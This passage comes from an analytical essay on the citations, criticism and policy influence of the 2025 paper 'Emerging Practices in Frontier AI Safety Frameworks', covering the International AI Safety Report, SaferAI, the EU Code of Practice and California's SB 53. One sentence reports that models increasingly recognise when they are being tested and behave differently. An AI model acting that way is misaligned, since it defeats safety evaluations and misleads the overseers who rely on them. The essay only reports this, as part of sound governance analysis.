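All six citations are for general descriptions. Bengio and colleagues cite other papers that Buhl wrote or co-wrote for particular practices, such as safety cases, and cite SaferAI and others for doubts about whether frameworks work. The paper was also dated by then. The 2026 report's table of frameworks includes OpenAI's version 2, Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, all newer than the paper. The paper's general points still hold, but METR's December 2025 inventory would have been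 a more current source for most of them.

Bucknall belonged to the writing group for the November update and was one of three chapter leads for the full report. UK AISI staff also served in the secretariat for both, so the citations don't show that the paper had reached anyone who wouldn't have known about it anyway. The citations aren't improper, since someone who has surveyed a subject will naturally cite the survey, and outside experts and companies reviewed the full report in draft.

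The same caution applies to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an October 2025 memo from the University of Oxford. Bucknall is one of its 23 authors, so any citation of "Emerging Practices" in it would be another self-citation. The memo matters more as a source of doubts about safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues cite it for the finding that these frameworks don't yet fully align with international risk management standards.

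The fifth citation is in a post by the AI Security Institute, which says its work on safety cases builds on "our paper on emerging practices in safety frameworks". This is good evidence that the paper was useful inside the institute, where Buhl was working on both safety cases and safety frameworks.

The people who write about frameworks form a small circle. SaferAI's citation comes from none of the paper's authors, but it comes from people who have worked with one of them, Bucknall. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who co-wrote its ratings, was a chapter lead alongside him for the 2026 report. Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the ratings, co-wrote the Oxford memo with him.

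### A reference to a different document

SaferAI's revision appears to refer to the paper a second time when it lists UK AISI, METR and the Frontier Model Forum as organisations that have analysed frameworks without scoring them. But its reference for UK AISI leads to *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the 2023 government document.

The UK government published that document on 27 October 2023, shortly before the first AI Safety Summit, to help leading companies write their safety policies and help others read them. It sets out nine processes, beginning with responsible capability scaling, which means managing risk as a company builds more capable models.

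SaferAI may well have meant the 2025 paper. This is an inference from SaferAI's reference list, which credits the 2023 document to a government department, not to UK AISI, and lists the 2025 paper separately. The titles are also easy to mix up. Alternatively, SaferAI may have meant the 2023 document, which doesn't score companies either, and named the wrong body as its author.

Mistaken references are common enough in this literature to make the first explanation believable. The November 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues cites a Californian law when it mentions China's governance framework. When it cites METR on the contents of company frameworks, the reference is to a study forecasting the effects of faster AI research. Anyone counting citations of the 2025 paper should therefore check what each one refers to.

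The 2023 document seems to be better known than *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures for reducing AI risk from 13 documents that they considered foundational and widely discussed. The 13 include the 2023 document but not *Emerging Practices*. The 2023 document supplied 170 of the measures, about a fifth of the total, and only a profile from the US standards agency NIST supplied more.

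Saeri and colleagues omitted the paper even though they included several other documents from 2025, one of them a draft of the EU code, so its date doesn't explain the omission. They chose their sources informally, by following up the references in an initial set and searching for work by prominent authors and organisations, and could have missed a relevant paper by chance. They also wanted documents that proposed a structured list of measures, and may have decided that a summary of other people's thinking didn't qualify. The omission is modest evidence that the paper was not widely discussed, and a reason to check whether praise for British guidance on "emerging" safety practices refers to the 2023 document instead.

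### Criticism

Nobody appears to have published a criticism of the paper itself. The citations suggest that readers had little reason to write a rebuttal, though they may also have agreed with it. Most people who cite the paper do so to support a claim that few would dispute, and it doesn't rank companies or propose rules. However, some criticisms of similar work could apply to it.

In the first version of its ratings paper, in December 2025, SaferAI complained that existing assessments of frameworks were too abstract. Its revision adds that they describe a single moment and provide no numerical baseline for measuring progress on specific practices. This added criticism is true of the 2025 paper but not very damaging, since Buhl and colleagues didn't set out to measure progress. The complaint about abstraction has more force because SaferAI's own suggestions are so specific, running to more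 than 100,000 words with the reasoning behind them.

Abstract guidance also makes it easy for people to agree on a word while meaning different things by it. Saeri and colleagues found that people use "red teaming", which broadly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, for quite different activities by different actors. According to Bengio and colleagues, what a red team finds can depend on its members, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. One company might pay outside biologists to probe a model for a month, while another asks its own staff to try a few dozen prompts in an afternoon. Both could truthfully say they had adopted the practice. Expert recognition of a practice therefore means much less if the experts recognise only its name.

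Bengio and colleagues observe that company frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent, though both are already serious problems. This criticism of scope also applies to Buhl and colleagues' paper, which adopts the Commitments' focus on severe risks. I think it would be unfair to press the criticism far, because a company can address other harms in other policies.

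A common complaint about safety frameworks is that they leave out risk governance. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made it in a 2025 report, *Why Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Need to Include Risk Governance*. The complaint doesn't apply to the paper, which has governance as one of its three core areas.

The most serious problem is that a practice can become popular without anyone knowing whether it works. Bengio and colleagues note that certain measures are gaining popularity while evidence that they are robust in practice remains limited. They also report that there is no established way to check, before a release, whether a developer was right to accept the remaining risk, and that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow their own frameworks. A survey of expert opinion has the same weakness even when it is done well. Buhl and colleagues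 at least acknowledge how little evidence supports the practices by calling them "emerging".

The best defence of "Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" is that early guidance needs to be flexible. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Guidance that companies can adapt is a reasonable response. It also lets companies try different approaches, and the November 2025 update suggests that this variety may eventually reveal which ones work best.

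If the paper had told companies in February 2025 to treat a certain score on a named test as the limit of safety, that rule would have aged much worse than vague advice to test thoroughly. Models have since become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them and to behave differently as a result. Leading models can also improve until they all score near the top of a test, which then no longer distinguishes between them.

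This defence was strong in February 2025 but has weakened since. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the state's safety law, including by breaking promises in the developer's own framework. That gives companies a reason to make their promises as vague as the law allows. Guidance written today would need to explain how precise a promise should be and when flexibility becomes a way to avoid responsibility.

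### Evidence of influence on policy

Evidence that the paper influenced an official text could be a citation, the involvement of one of the paper's authors in drafting, or similar content. A citation shows that somebody involved knew of the paper, although it may not have affected what they wrote. An author who helped draft the text could plausibly have introduced the paper's ideas, but would have brought many other ideas too. Similar content is the weakest evidence of the three.

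The paper's closest thing to an official citation is in the *International AI Safety Report*. The British government owns the report's copyright, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition. But the report makes no specific policy recommendations and doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments involved. It may have brought the paper to policymakers' attention, but they would have learned from the sentences citing it only that frameworks are alike in some ways and different in others.

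The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December. Signing is voluntary, but signatories that develop the most advanced models must have a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. This makes the code the closest official counterpart to "Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks". The paper came out five months before the code and could have influenced it, but there is no evidence that the code cites the paper or that Buhl, Bucknall or Masterson helped to draft it.

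The only remaining evidence that the paper influenced the code is that the two are similar. Both cover risk assessment, mitigation and the allocation of responsibility, but so does almost any account of risk management. SaferAI says its own criteria, borrowed from other industries, are also similar to some of the code's provisions, so on similarity alone it could claim influence in much the same way as Buhl and colleagues.

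The paper's influence is hard to establish because all these writers could draw on the same material. The UK government's nine processes date from October 2023, and the Commitments date from May 2024. Several companies had published frameworks before the paper existed, and METR had already listed what those frameworks had in common. A drafter who had never heard of the 2025 paper could have taken capability thresholds, model testing and security for model weights from these sources.

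Similarities between a law and the paper are weak evidence that the law's drafters used the paper, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 25% chance that they used it. If they did, there is a 95% chance that the law would mention capability thresholds. If they relied only on the Commitments and company frameworks, the chance is 90%. Finding thresholds in the law would then raise the probability that they used the paper from 25% to about 26%.

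It would be much better evidence of influence if a law or code repeated something found only in the paper, such as an unusual phrase, a practice that no company had adopted, or a mistake. No such match is known.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and for reporting incidents. Legislators introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, about a month before Buhl and colleagues submitted their paper, though the paper could still have influenced later amendments. But the idea of regulating frontier developers was already familiar in California from SB 1047, a 2024 bill from which Saeri and colleagues extracted ten risk measures. The Commitments had also asked companies to publish frameworks, so legislators had an obvious model for that requirement.

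SB 53 does not cite the paper, but this means little because statutes seldom cite research papers. California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI policy is more likely to cite it, since expert reports normally name their sources, but no citation there is known. Such a citation would show that advisers to the state knew of the paper, but connecting the paper with a clause in the law would take further evidence. There is also no known sign that the paper's authors helped to write either text.

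Influence on policy is most plausible in the United Kingdom, where the paper came from a government institute. Its authors had access to officials that most researchers lack, and UK AISI had helped organise the November 2024 conference on frameworks. But the institute lists the paper as research, so its contents aren't necessarily government policy. The 2023 document is better described as policy, since the government issued it while preparing for a summit.

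Britain has no frontier AI law that could reflect the paper's ideas. The government had committed to legislating on the most powerful AI systems, but its *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.
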